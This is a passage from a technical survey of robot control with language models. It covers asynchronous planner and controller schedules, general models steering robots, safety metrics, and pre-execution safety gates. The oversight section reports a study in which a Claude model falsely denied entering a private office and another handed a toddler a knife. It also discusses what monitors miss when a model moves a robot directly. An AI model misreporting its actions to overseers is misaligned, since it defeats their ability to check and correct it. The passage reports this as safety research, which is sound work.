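None of these experiments compared all three triggers on the same runs. Because their weaknesses differ, the best choice is probably a combination, with an anomaly detector for unfamiliar scenes, conditions for measurable changes, and a time limit on every plan. The time limit matters most when the other triggers miss a hazard, but it must be short to be useful. With the 12 s horizon in Qiu and Schotten's test, a car at 50 km/h would travel 167 m before the plan expired. Designers of learned robot policies that act on stale context face a similar choice about how long to rely on an old result.

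## Robot experiments: planner and controller on separate clocks

Conditions and time limits determine how long a machine may rely on an old plan. Robot designers must also decide whether the fast controller should wait for the slow planner's next result or keep using the last one. Most robots used to study this choice run VLAs in which a slow VLM guides a fast motion model through a learned interface. The physical tests are small, often 10 to 24 trials per condition, so most detailed comparisons come from simulation.

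### Three schedules

Suppose a VLM takes 200 ms to process an image, and the motion model takes 50 ms to turn the result into movement. The designer can make the motion model wait for a new VLM result before each update, run the VLM once for every four movement updates, or let both run continuously, with the motion model reading the VLM's latest output.

| Schedule | Movement updates per second | Longest gap between updates | Greatest age of the VLM's image when an update starts |
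|---|---|---|---|
| Wait every time | 4 | 250 ms | 200 ms |
| One VLM run per four updates | 10 on average | 250 ms | 350 ms |
| Separate clocks | 20 | 50 ms | 400 ms |

The first two rows assume that the VLM and the motion model take turns. With separate clocks, a VLM result is 200 ms old when it arrives and stays in use for another 200 ms. The robot reacts most often under this schedule, but its context (the VLM output that guides the motion model) is also the oldest.

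*LaST₀* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs its slow and fast parts at a fixed ratio. The slow part predicts compressed versions of future images, object shapes and robot positions, and the fast part reuses each prediction for a set number of steps. In ten simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 75% to 79% of the time when the slow part ran on every step, every second step or every fourth step, and 74% when it ran on every eighth. Training on a mixture of ratios and then running the slow part on every fourth step raised the success rate to 82%. On six tasks with physical Franka arms, LaST₀ averaged 72%, compared with 59% for π₀.₅, a widely used VLA. The physical tests compared complete models, so they do not show which schedule is best.

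A fixed ratio suits a slow part that takes about the same time on every run. Separate clocks are more practical if the time varies, for instance because the model runs on a remote server. In *HIPC* (2026), a humanoid system, the planner publishes a new reference motion twice a second and the controller tracks the latest one at 50 Hz. The robot keeps moving during planning, so the software predicts where it will be at handover and adjusts the goal accordingly. *HAVANA* (2026), a navigation system, gives the fast part the age of each plan and keeps the robot still until the first plan arrives.

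### DASH: the same control rate with any VLM

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at XPENG Robotics that runs three programs at the same time. One handles the cameras and motors, and broadcasts images and joint positions without waiting for a reply. The other two run the VLM and the motion model. Whenever either model finishes a calculation, its program starts the next one from the newest queued message and discards the rest.

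On the team's graphics card, image preparation took 15 ms and the motion model 35 ms, enough for 20 updates a second (20 Hz). The VLM took 53 ms with 0.8 billion parameters and 193 ms with 8 billion. When each movement had to wait for the VLM, the control rate fell from 9.7 Hz with the smallest VLM to 4.1 Hz with the largest. With DASH, the control rate was 20 Hz for every VLM size.

DASH cuts the delay between an observation and the movement based on it to 50 ms, but a slower VLM still makes the context older. Wang and colleagues treat the two separately and put the context's age at one VLM latency, or 193 ms for the largest model, although that is only its age when it arrives.

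To make up for this, the motion model has its own smaller image encoder, which processes the newest camera image at every update, so a change in an object's position can affect the arm within about 50 ms. The team also trained the motion model by pairing each current image with VLM output from an earlier frame. They chose the gap at random between zero and the longest delay they had measured on the running system. The model isn't given the size of the gap, so it has to learn from these examples how much to rely on each input.

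DASH also has to align overlapping predictions from the motion model. The model predicts a short sequence of movements each time, and DASH averages successive sequences where they overlap to smooth the motion. If a new sequence arrives 0.6 of a control step after the last one, rounding up to a full step makes the robot skip ahead, and repeated rounding makes its motion too fast and jerky. DASH therefore measures the actual interval and interpolates between steps.

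#### Results in simulation and on a humanoid

The RoboTwin simulator normally pauses while a model computes. Wang and colleagues changed it so that each result arrived only after its measured latency, while the simulated robot continued its previous movement. They ran 250 episodes per condition across 50 tasks.

| VLM parameters | Movement waits for VLM | Separate clocks, ordinary training | DASH |
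|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

With ordinary training, the robot did no better on separate clocks than when it waited for the VLM, even though it updated its movements two to five times as often. Training on old context added 3 to 7 percentage points. DASH did better than waiting at all four VLM sizes, but the advantage at any single size is small enough to be chance. The test shows that designers can enlarge the VLM without slowing the robot, but the largest VLM did little better than the smallest.

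Fresh images made a larger difference. When the team removed the motion model's image encoder from the 4-billion-parameter version, its success rate fell from 69.5% to 55.0%.

On a physical humanoid with dexterous hands, DASH completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, while a version that waited completed 16 of 24. The waiting version also used a fixed offset to line up its movement sequences, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to that offset. The result therefore supports the complete system but does not show how much of the gain came from separate clocks. The objects mostly stayed still, and the team leaves faster-changing tasks to future work.

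### The popcorn kiosk

*Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, published in December 2025, describes a similar design that the company Astribot tested on a physical two-armed robot. A 3-billion-parameter VLM runs 1 to 3 times a second and writes its output to a shared buffer. The motion model reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second and combines its contents with new images. Astribot trained both parts together, with random delays of up to 25 camera frames between their inputs.

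The robot had to pick up a cup, turn to a popcorn machine, fill the cup and put it back on the table. It completed 18 of 20 trials with Astribot's full system, 17 with π₀, an earlier model in the same family as π₀.₅, and 11 with the slow part alone. A one-trial difference is negligible, so the main gain over π₀ was speed, at 32.3 Hz compared with 12.5 Hz. Some of that gain may come from compilation, because Astribot compiled its fast part with a tool that speeds up models but ran π₀ in its standard form.

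The gap was larger when the cup was in an unfamiliar position. The full system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and π₀ in 1 of 10. When the cup had fallen over, was upside down or had disappeared, the robot was supposed to return to its starting pose and wait. The full system did this in 23 of 24 trials and π₀ in 22. The full system was much worse at following an unusual instruction. When told to close a cabinet door in a scene that also suited the popcorn task, it did so in only 3 of 7 trials. In a typical failure, it picked up the cup instead. A faster motion model cannot correct this kind of error, because the robot is doing the wrong task.

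### ARP: how old can the context be?

*Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) applies separate clocks at two levels. Asynchronous Robot Policies (ARP) is a VLA whose VLM updates its context about twice a second. A smaller motion model works from current images, and the arm receives 15 commands a second. Unlike DASH, ARP gives the motion model the context's age. ARP-Agent adds a planner above ARP.

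The team measured the effect of old context in simulation, with 960 runs per condition on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tabletop tasks.

| Age of the VLM context | Success |
|---|---|
| New for every movement sequence | 20.5% |
| 0.5 s | 23.4% |
| 1.1 or 1.6 s | 15.6% |
| 1.1 or 1.6 s, but labelled as new | 11.2% |
| 2.1 to 3.7 s | 9.9% |

Context half a second old did no harm. The small gain at that age may not be real, because the team ran that test with an earlier version of the software. Context more than 2 s old halved success, but all of it was older than any context in the training data. Telling the model the context's correct age helped when the context was more than a second old.

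In a separate simulation, a ball or cylinder rolled towards the arm, and in most runs its velocity changed suddenly during the reach. A small version of ARP grasped the object 44.7% of the time, compared with 12.7% for a π₀-style policy trained on the same demonstrations. The DASH tests used mostly static tasks, so this is better evidence that fresh images help a robot react.

ARP also ran on a physical Franka arm, with ten trials per task and 90 s per trial. It made about 2.4 times as much progress as π₀.₅ at putting toy vegetables in a bowl and did better with marker pens, but it was worse at stacking cups. Dey and colleagues tested ARP-Agent only in simulation.

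### ARP-Agent: cheaper without waiting, but less successful

ARP-Agent's planner is a 32-billion-parameter VLM that writes a list of the remaining steps, such as "pick up the orange" and "place it on the plate". The robot works through the current list while the planner writes a new one. In the RoboLab-120 tests, the median plan was 9.6 s old when it arrived.

The software therefore edits each new plan before using it. Suppose the planner's image shows an orange on the table, so its list begins with picking up the orange. If the robot is already holding the orange when the list arrives, the software deletes that step and goes on to the step of placing it. It also removes opening steps that do not fit the gripper's state, such as placing an object when the gripper is empty.

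The action in progress normally continues. To prevent constant interruptions, the system lets the planner stop an action only once per object, and only if the planner's image was taken at least 3 s after the action began. With a latency of 9.6 s, the earliest interruption would come about 12.6 s into the action. By then, a robot that had picked up the wrong object might already have put it down.

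Dey and colleagues compared this version with one that waited for the planner. Their longer test, RoboLab-Long, has 44 tasks with up to ten subgoals each.

| System | RoboLab-120 success | RoboLab-Long success | RoboLab-Long subgoals completed | Planner cost per RoboLab-Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP alone | 25.2% | 16.8% | 49.8% | none |
| ARP-Agent, not waiting | 43.9% | 28.4% | 62.1% | $0.010 |
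| ARP-Agent, waiting | 47.2% | 36.1% | 64.3% | $0.113 |

ARP-Agent also has a planner, a depth camera, an object detector and programmed movement routines, so the rise from 16.8% to 28.4% on RoboLab-Long does not measure the benefit of separate clocks. A better comparison is between the two versions of ARP-Agent. Running without waiting cut the planner's estimated cost by about 90%, but the robot completed fewer tasks, and none of those with eight to ten subgoals. Some of the saving came from a change of format, because the waiting planner issued one command at a time in a growing conversation, whereas the other wrote a whole plan from a short prompt.

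The team also slowed the planner artificially to test the effect of delay. On RoboLab-120, success fell from 43.9% to 41.4% when the median plan was 19.9 s old, and to 35.5% when it was 43.7 s old. Even 35.5% was better than ARP alone, probably because objects on these tables rarely move unless the robot moves them.

#### When planning uses up the time limit

In the waiting version of ARP-Agent, the simulation stopped while the planner worked, an advantage no physical robot has. This version made 13.7 planner calls per run on RoboLab-120. If each call took 5 s, a physical robot would stand still for more than a minute per task.

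Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *RA-RT*, counted planning, perception, movement and retries against a single time limit. With the same remote model as planner, robots that did not wait completed more tasks than robots that did, on all three simulated benchmarks and within reasonable time limits. Dey and colleagues found the opposite, and the treatment of time is a likely reason for the difference. Waiting gives the planner newer information but leaves less time for the task.

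RA-RT reduces waiting by letting the planner queue the next skill with a condition for starting it. While the robot carries a cup to a tray, the planner can queue "release" to run if the cup arrives safely. Local software checks the condition and starts the skill in 4 ms, compared with about 1.4 s for another model call. The planner may queue a skill this way only when it already has the skill's details and local software can check the condition. If it needs a new image to find a free space on the tray, it has to wait. If the cup slips, the local software stops the arm and clears the queue before the planner responds.

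The software also counts physical actions and labels any object position measured before the latest action as out of date, so the robot doesn't reach for where a cup used to be. Zhang and colleagues ran their 9-billion-parameter planner on four physical robot set-ups without training it on real-robot data.

In *MotorMind* (2026), the robot waits for each movement decision, but a monitor watches the scene continuously and can interrupt. If the robot has grasped the wrong object, it stops at the next break between actions and discards the queued placement. This design suits tasks in which the robot can safely pause.

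### Slow Brain, Fast Planner: old advice on a pavement

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a delivery robot on streets and campus paths with pedestrians. The "fast planner" is local software that, five times a second, proposes and scores 64 possible paths for the next 4 s. A VLM receives a camera image with the 18 highest-scoring paths drawn on it and returns either the number of one path or a decision to stop.

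In about 2,000 recorded scenes chosen for difficulty, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the local software's first choice was on average 1.64 m from the path a human operator had driven, while the best VLM's was 1.16 m away. But the VLM did worse than the local software in routine scenes, so the team combined the two.

By the time the VLM answers, the robot has moved and the local software has proposed new paths. The robot therefore doesn't follow the chosen path itself, but favours new paths that resemble the part of it still ahead. In one version, called Score Fusion, the score of each new path is

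S = S₁ + λ · e^(−Δt/τ) · Sim

S₁ is the local software's score, and Sim is higher for paths closer to the VLM's choice. λ sets the VLM's influence, Δt is the age of its choice, and τ controls how quickly that influence fades. On the physical robot, τ was 5 s. At the median response time of 2.7 s, the VLM's choice had 58% of its original weight, and after 5 s the robot ignored it. Another version, Probability Fusion, converts the local software's and the VLM's preferences into probabilities and limits the VLM's share. With the robot's settings, that share was 75% for a new answer and about 44% after 2.7 s.

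The team first tested delays from 0 to 5 s in simulation. With a 5 s delay, the robot reached its destination in more than 80% of runs with Score Fusion and about 78% with Probability Fusion. When it instead followed the last path it had received until the next answer arrived, the success rate fell sharply at delays above 2 s and was almost zero at 4 s. The simulator had no pedestrians, and the stand-in for the VLM always picked the best available path. The test therefore shows that the method preserves good advice during a delay, but it doesn't show how the method handles bad advice.

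The physical robot drove five routes using a cloud VLM over a mobile connection. A safety operator took over whenever the robot was about to leave the pavement, hit something or otherwise become unsafe.

| Method | Takeovers per 100 m | Takeovers per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Local software alone | 3.49 | 0.99 |
| Follow the VLM's old path until the next answer | 8.15 | 1.19 |
| Score Fusion | 1.31 | 0.37 |
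| Probability Fusion | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Following old paths was more than twice as bad as using no VLM when measured by distance, but only 20% worse when measured by time, because the robot covered about half as much ground per minute when following old paths. Probability Fusion was best on both measures. The speed limit was 0.5 m/s, so the robot moved at most 1.35 m during a typical VLM call.

Peng and colleagues call any choice by the VLM "safe by construction" because the local software has already checked the paths, but their own evidence contradicts this. In one published image, several of the proposed paths lead towards a pedestrian, and the operator still had to intervene with every method. The robot would need a separate safety monitor to support the claim.

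### Why task success is a weak measure of safety

A task success rate usually leaves out dangers that a person averted, some of which a takeover rate includes. If a robot arm knocks over a glass, squeezes a tomato too hard and passes 2 cm from someone's hand, the trial may still count as a success because the tomato ends up in the bowl. Dey and colleagues scored their physical trials from the final scene alone, so a vegetable dropped and picked up again counted the same as one placed cleanly.

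Counting near misses can change which model looks best. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robot arms around simulated people. Of four learned models, π₀ completed the most tasks (19%), but ACT stayed further from people on average, spent less time within 10 cm of them and touched them in the fewest runs (10.2%). The benchmark already counts a collision with a person as a failure, so its success rate leaves out only the close passes. Ranking the models by success rate would still put the wrong one first for working near people.

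Contact with objects is also common. In *RoboPRO* (2026), collisions occurred at rates of 0.09 to 0.15 even in uncluttered simulated scenes, and some successful runs involved unsafe contact. Damage also depends on force, which cameras measure poorly. *RATE* (2026) uses touch sensors, including on physical robots, and counts a success as contact-safe only if the sensor's deepest indentation stays below a preset limit. Indentation is only a proxy for force, but measuring it can reveal a crushed object that a final photograph would miss.

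Other hazards depend on the order of events. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated runs against rules such as keeping a stable grip until release, or sanitising the gripper between touching raw food and touching a clean bowl. Some successful runs broke these rules, and models with higher success rates were not necessarily safer.

Counting violations favors a robot that does nothing, because it breaks few rules. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which each rule applied, so a robot that drops one object out of two is rated worse than one that drops two out of twenty. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports safe and unsafe successes and failures separately, along with how often the robot touched the objects it was supposed to handle.

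The DASH and ARP-Agent comparisons of waiting and not waiting report neither contact force nor the closest distance to a person, so they cannot show which schedule would be safer in a kitchen with someone beside the robot. Those measures matter because a robot acting on old context might reach the same final scene by a more dangerous route.

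## Robot experiments: general models that call skills or move the robot directly

The motion models in systems such as DASH and ARP learn from robot demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. In September 2026, researchers began testing whether a robot still needs this trained layer between the planner and the local controller. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a general VLM that was unusually good at 3D modelling. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five attempts.

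A general model can control a robot without the trained layer by calling ready-made skills. It can also choose each position of the robot's hand itself, which researchers call direct control. Ordinary control software still calculates the joint angles and drives the motors.

### HomeBody: a general model with a library of skills

*Being-0* (Yuan, Bai and colleagues, March 2025) puts an extra VLM called the Connector between a humanoid's planner and its skills. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Stanford and Caltech, instead connects Astra directly to a skill library on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The team put the robot in a kitchen it had never seen.

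Before its first task, the robot explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where it should go, and the robot records video, depth images, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra uses this data to build a 3D replica of the kitchen in a simulator. The replica and stored images serve as the planner's spatial memory, so it can account for objects that are out of view. When a person asked for medicine, the planner used the stored images to work out which drawer to open. If someone had moved the medicine after the exploration, the robot would probably have gone to the old drawer first.

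The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. The planner gives each skill a target, such as an object in the camera image or a point in the room. It then uses the skill's reported outcome and new images to choose the next step. The skill can make some corrections itself by retrying without a new plan.

This kind of feedback saves time as well as preventing failures. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026) describes a simulated test in which researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

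HomeBody removes the VLA but keeps the fast software. The robot opens a drawer with a single skill, which includes lining up its hand with the handle, hooking it and walking backwards without falling. Huh and colleagues trained no new policy for the kitchen, though the system may still use components that were already trained.

The kitchen evidence is a demonstration of two jobs, fetching the medicine and tidying up coffee bags and spoiled cartons. It shows that the robot can do both in an unfamiliar room, but measuring a success rate would require repeated runs. The videos give some idea of speed. Most of the skills play at 1.25 times real speed, while picking an object out of a drawer plays at 14 times and then 4 times. The project's website also lets visitors replay a cleanup in the 3D replica, but this is an illustration, not a recorded run. To test whether the VLA was unnecessary, the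 team would have to run the same jobs with and without one.

### Toloka's comparison on a physical robot

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data and services to AI developers, so this is a vendor's report of its own test. The robot's controller stayed the same throughout, and each test had 20 fixed scenes. In the simpler test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to choose the right ones by name from three objects and two containers.

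The robot succeeded in 18 of the 20 harder scenes (90%) when Astra steered the arm from camera images. A classical stack, which detected the objects, built a 3D scene and planned a path, succeeded in 6 of 20 (30%). That gap is too large to be chance, but the classical stack was a weak baseline. Astra had written its code, and Toropov estimates that one engineer can now build such a system in a couple of evenings. The stack failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its code had to cover each case in advance.

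Choosing predefined motions from text descriptions worked badly in Toloka's tests, probably because a text description leaves out details such as the angle of an object. Astra succeeded in 25% of the simpler scenes, compared with 60% for the classical stack, and a classifier model called Jev succeeded in none. HomeBody also uses predefined skills, but its planner can see the scene and point to a target, so Toloka's result is weak evidence against skills in general.

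Steering from images cost about $5 per episode, and the team had to adjust for the model's latency. All the methods used Astra or Jev, so the test does not show how a VLA trained for the same robot would have done.

### AA-Robotics-Sim: practice, notes and new scenes

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) presents a larger test in simulation, AA-Robotics-Sim, which followed an October preview in which models controlled physical robot arms. Each model controls a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

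For each task, the model practises in five episodes, each in a different scene. Afterwards it keeps only the files it has written, which can contain notes, code and skills. The company then tests it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Each test run starts from the same copy of those files. An episode scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress.

| Model | Average score | Successful episodes out of 100 |
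|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving any of the packages in the room. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

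The practice episodes also make it harder to tell whether a middle layer is necessary, because a model that writes a routine during practice and runs it later has built its own skill library, in code that engineers can read.

### One planner, with and without a trained layer

RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks, allows a closer comparison because two groups used Astra on the same 800 test episodes. The tasks require memory. For example, the robot must find a cube under one of several containers after the containers have changed places.

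Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, kept a trained control layer below Astra. Astra writes one instruction at a time, usually with the image coordinates of the target, and a π₀.₅ model trained on RoboMME carries it out in batches of 16 steps. After each batch, a small VLM checks whether the robot has finished the instruction, and the system normally calls Astra again only if it has. The robot succeeded in 79.1% of episodes with an average of 3.6 calls to Astra.

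In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) removed both trained parts. Astra outputs the hand's next position and angle and whether to open or close the gripper, and a conventional motion planner moves the arm there. This version succeeded in 92.1% of episodes, with an average of 9.5 calls.

Three tasks account for most of the difference between direct control and the trained layer. Direct control inserted a peg in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with 9 for the trained layer. It also had 18 more successes at stopping a moving cube and 18 more at following a route with a stick. The trained layer did better at moving a cube, with 40 successes compared with 27.

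The trained layer seems to have limited performance. When researchers gave it the correct instruction at every stage, it still completed only 84.1% of episodes, so a better planner would probably not have matched direct control. However, the 13-point gap between the two Astra systems does not measure the effect of the trained layer alone, because the systems also differed in how much of the episode the planner could see. *LogLook* (2026) reports a similar pattern of failures in a trained layer. Its planner solved 93.5% of the test set with direct control, but when it used a learned motion model, that model's failures determined which episodes the robot failed.

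#### When the trained layer helps

The robotics company Galbot ran a broader set of simulated comparisons in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In Galbot's hybrid system, π₀.₅ proposes a sequence of movements, and Astra accepts the first part or substitutes its own correction.

| Tasks | π₀.₅ alone | Astra alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: two arms, long or delicate jobs | 16% (published results) | 26% | 48% |
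| RoboLab: mostly picking and placing | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa: mobile robot, jobs from π₀.₅'s training | 32% | 22% | 40% |
| RoboCasa: new combinations of jobs | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| Robot hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

The trained layer helped most when its training suited the task. π₀.₅ had been trained on RoboDojo's own tasks, and it supplied 86% of the hybrid's movements on that benchmark. It had no such training for RoboLab, where Galbot suggests that Astra may have wasted decisions correcting poor proposals. The RoboCasa results fit this explanation, because the hybrid did better than Astra alone on familiar tasks and worse on new combinations. But the samples are small. Astra and the hybrid differed by only three trials out of 50 on RoboLab, and each method had only 25 trials on the new combinations.

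Adding a planner can also make a robot worse at a task. π₀.₅ alone completed three of five attempts at setting up a coffee mug, while the two versions with Astra each failed all five.

The case for keeping trained components is strongest for controlling fingers and legs. In a task that required continuously turning a cylinder in the hand, a specialised controller stayed within tolerance for 77% of time steps, and Astra for 0.5%. To make a humanoid walk, Astra had to supply 1,625 consistent numbers for every half-second of movement, and none of its five attempts reached the goal. When Astra instead sent commands to a pretrained whole-body controller, the humanoid succeeded in 50 of 60 trials of tasks such as carrying and handing over objects. Anthropic (2026) likewise found that the general models it tested could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy.

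It is less clear how well general models can do precise work with simple grippers. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra ranked first of 43 systems on the full RoboDojo benchmark, but it succeeded in only 22% of episodes overall and 4% of those that required precision. In the RoboColiseum comparison, all four general models did worse than a dedicated robot policy on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. This may change quickly. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then improved greatly in three months. General models now hold the top two places in its index.

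### The cost of thinking between movements

Direct control needs more planner calls than calling skills does, and most of the simulations pause during each call. In the test by Jedlicki and colleagues, calls averaged 18.3 s, or nearly three minutes of waiting per episode. The three-tier system took 81 s for a whole episode, including the robot's movements.

The pause matters in the moving-cube task, where the robot had to press a button at the moment the cube reached a target. In one episode the cube reached the target 6 s after the start. Without a pause, this would have happened before a first call of average length had finished. A trained layer does not solve this problem by itself. When Chen, Fang and Liu let the simulation run during planning, the motion model used up its 1,300 permitted steps before Astra answered in most preliminary episodes.

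In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Astra took 28 minutes per RoboDojo episode, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies. On physical robots, some of their runs took about 20 minutes. Walking took the longest, and Galbot's last attempt needed 250 calls of about 40 s each, or nearly three hours of computation for 30 s of movement.

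Cost is less of an obstacle. The RoboMME run cost $0.39 per episode, compared with Toloka's $5, and a developer doesn't have to pay to collect demonstrations. But a trained policy would probably be cheaper as well as faster for a job that a robot does thousands of times a day.

### What a monitor loses when a layer goes

Each handover between layers can lose information. In the three-tier system, Astra might determine exactly how a peg should enter a hole but can pass on only a short instruction and a point in the image. With direct control, the same model interprets the scene and chooses the movement, so it can correct a bad approach without describing it to another model.

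However, passing instructions to a separate motion model lets Chen, Fang and Liu's software check each one against a list of permitted templates first. When the general model moves the robot directly, a monitor receives only a position, an angle and a gripper command, which could be the same for putting a knife on a table and putting it in a child's hand.

Zhou and colleagues restrict each request to 20 cm of movement and a quarter-turn, and their controller rejects steps that the joints cannot perform. They state that these checks do not guarantee collision-free motion. In their tests on physical robots, Astra succeeded at 40% of tasks without demonstrations, and the failures included unsafe grasps.

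Jedlicki and colleagues examined all 63 of their failed episodes, so we can estimate what a monitor would have caught. Three answers were unreadable, including a coordinate written partly in words, and simple software could have rejected them and asked again. In four episodes, the arm kept trying to reach a point beyond its range until time ran out, so a reach check would have helped. But in 12 others, the robot accidentally pressed a button while Astra described the movement as only moving closer. A monitor that read this description would have approved the movement, and would have needed an accurate model of the fingertips and the button to catch the error.

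The model's own judgement cannot reliably replace these checks. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so a monitor should not rely on the model's account of what the robot did. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

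The effect on oversight depends on which layer the designer removes. Replacing a VLA's unreadable internal vector with positions and written descriptions may make the robot easier to check. Removing named skills makes it harder to check, because a name like "open the drawer" gives a purpose that software or a person can compare with the request. HomeBody drops the VLA but keeps the named skills, so it is easier to supervise than a design in which the model moves the robot directly. The slowness of direct control currently helps with oversight, because 18 s between movements is long enough for a person to look at each one, but faster models will remove this advantage.

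## Tests of systems that check plans for danger

A robot can carry out every step of a plan without hitting anything and still cause harm. Suppose someone asks a household robot to put the shopping away, and it plans to put a box of dishwasher tablets in a low cupboard. The robot can reach the cupboard, the box fits, and the arm stays well away from people, but a toddler could later open the cupboard and swallow a tablet. Similarly, a car might plan to continue along a street where firefighters have laid a hose. The hose is only a few centimetres high, so the car can drive over it, but doing so could cut off the water.

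Software can look for such hazards in the instruction, the plan or the motion. "Put the shopping away" is harmless, so a check on the instruction would pass it. A check on the plan could catch the problem if it had the list of steps and the information that a toddler lived there. A check on the motion would keep the arm from striking the child, but it would allow a gentle movement into a cupboard. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler example of "Move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff, so the words alone don't show whether the command is safe.

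### What planners refuse without a separate check

The simplest safeguard is the planner's own refusal. RoboHarm, a benchmark that the group Robocurve published in September 2026, tested this safeguard on real two-armed robots. Three models each received five hazardous instructions 20 times, and only 22 of the 300 trials produced a safety refusal (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

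Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the other 80 requests. GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The 97% in the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is for Astra alone. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, cannot refuse in words. It completed only six trials, mostly because it lacked the skill.

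In the doll task, the instruction contained a violent verb. In another task, the instruction was to pour two containers into the same cup, and only the labels showed that the contents were dangerous together. Fable's results suggest that it recognised dangerous words more reliably than dangerous objects, but five scenes with one wording each are too few to settle this. Robocurve's records also do not fully establish which appliances had power or what the containers held, so the test measures what the models attempted, not how much harm they would have done.

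### SafeGate: authorising a command

SafeGate adds a separate check before planning begins. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues introduced it in April 2026 in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. One of their example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter".

A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command and the room together, and finally with the person included. At each stage it checks for physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's safe limits, and dangerous after-effects. Obi and colleagues adapted these categories from the international safety standards for personal care robots (ISO 13482) and machinery (ISO 12100). The model rates the severity of each hazard and assesses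 whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age.

Next, SafeGate matches each hazard to a template in a library that the team wrote by hand. A template contains the conditions that would prevent one type of hazard. Fixed rules then determine the outcome, and the first rule that applies wins:

1. Refuse if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with throwing a knife at someone.
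2. Ask the user if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Stop and request a new template if a hazard matches nothing in the library.
4. Ask if critical information is missing.
5. Ask if the model is unsure that it has correctly identified a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For the coffee command, rule 4 would lead the system to ask the daughter's age. If she is 25, the analysis runs again with that answer and the command may pass.

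The rules always give the same result for the same input, but a language model supplies the input. If the model's output leaves out both the risk of scalding and the fact that the age is missing, none of the first five rules applies and the robot gets permission by default.

### Turning safety conditions into a contract

When SafeGate authorises a command, it combines the conditions from the matching templates into a contract. An invariant must hold at all times, a guard must hold before a particular action, and an abort condition must never become true. For the coffee, an invariant might require a lid on any hot drink within 1 m of a person. A guard might require the daughter to be within reach before the robot hands over the cup, and an abort condition might be a small child within 1 m of it.

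The planner receives the contract as written instructions and produces a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Before the robot moves, a verifier works out the state of the room after each action, from the starting state s₀ onwards. The states record where people and objects are, what is hot or sharp, and which doors are open. A logic solver called Z3 helps to check that

- every invariant holds in every state sᵢ,
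- if an action aᵢ has a guard, the guard holds in the state just before it, sᵢ₋₁, and
- no abort condition holds in any state.

If the plan fails, the planner can try to repair it. After a set number of failed repairs, SafeGate refuses the command.

While the robot works, a monitor repeats the checks on the current scene. It evaluates guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions both times. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override the halt.

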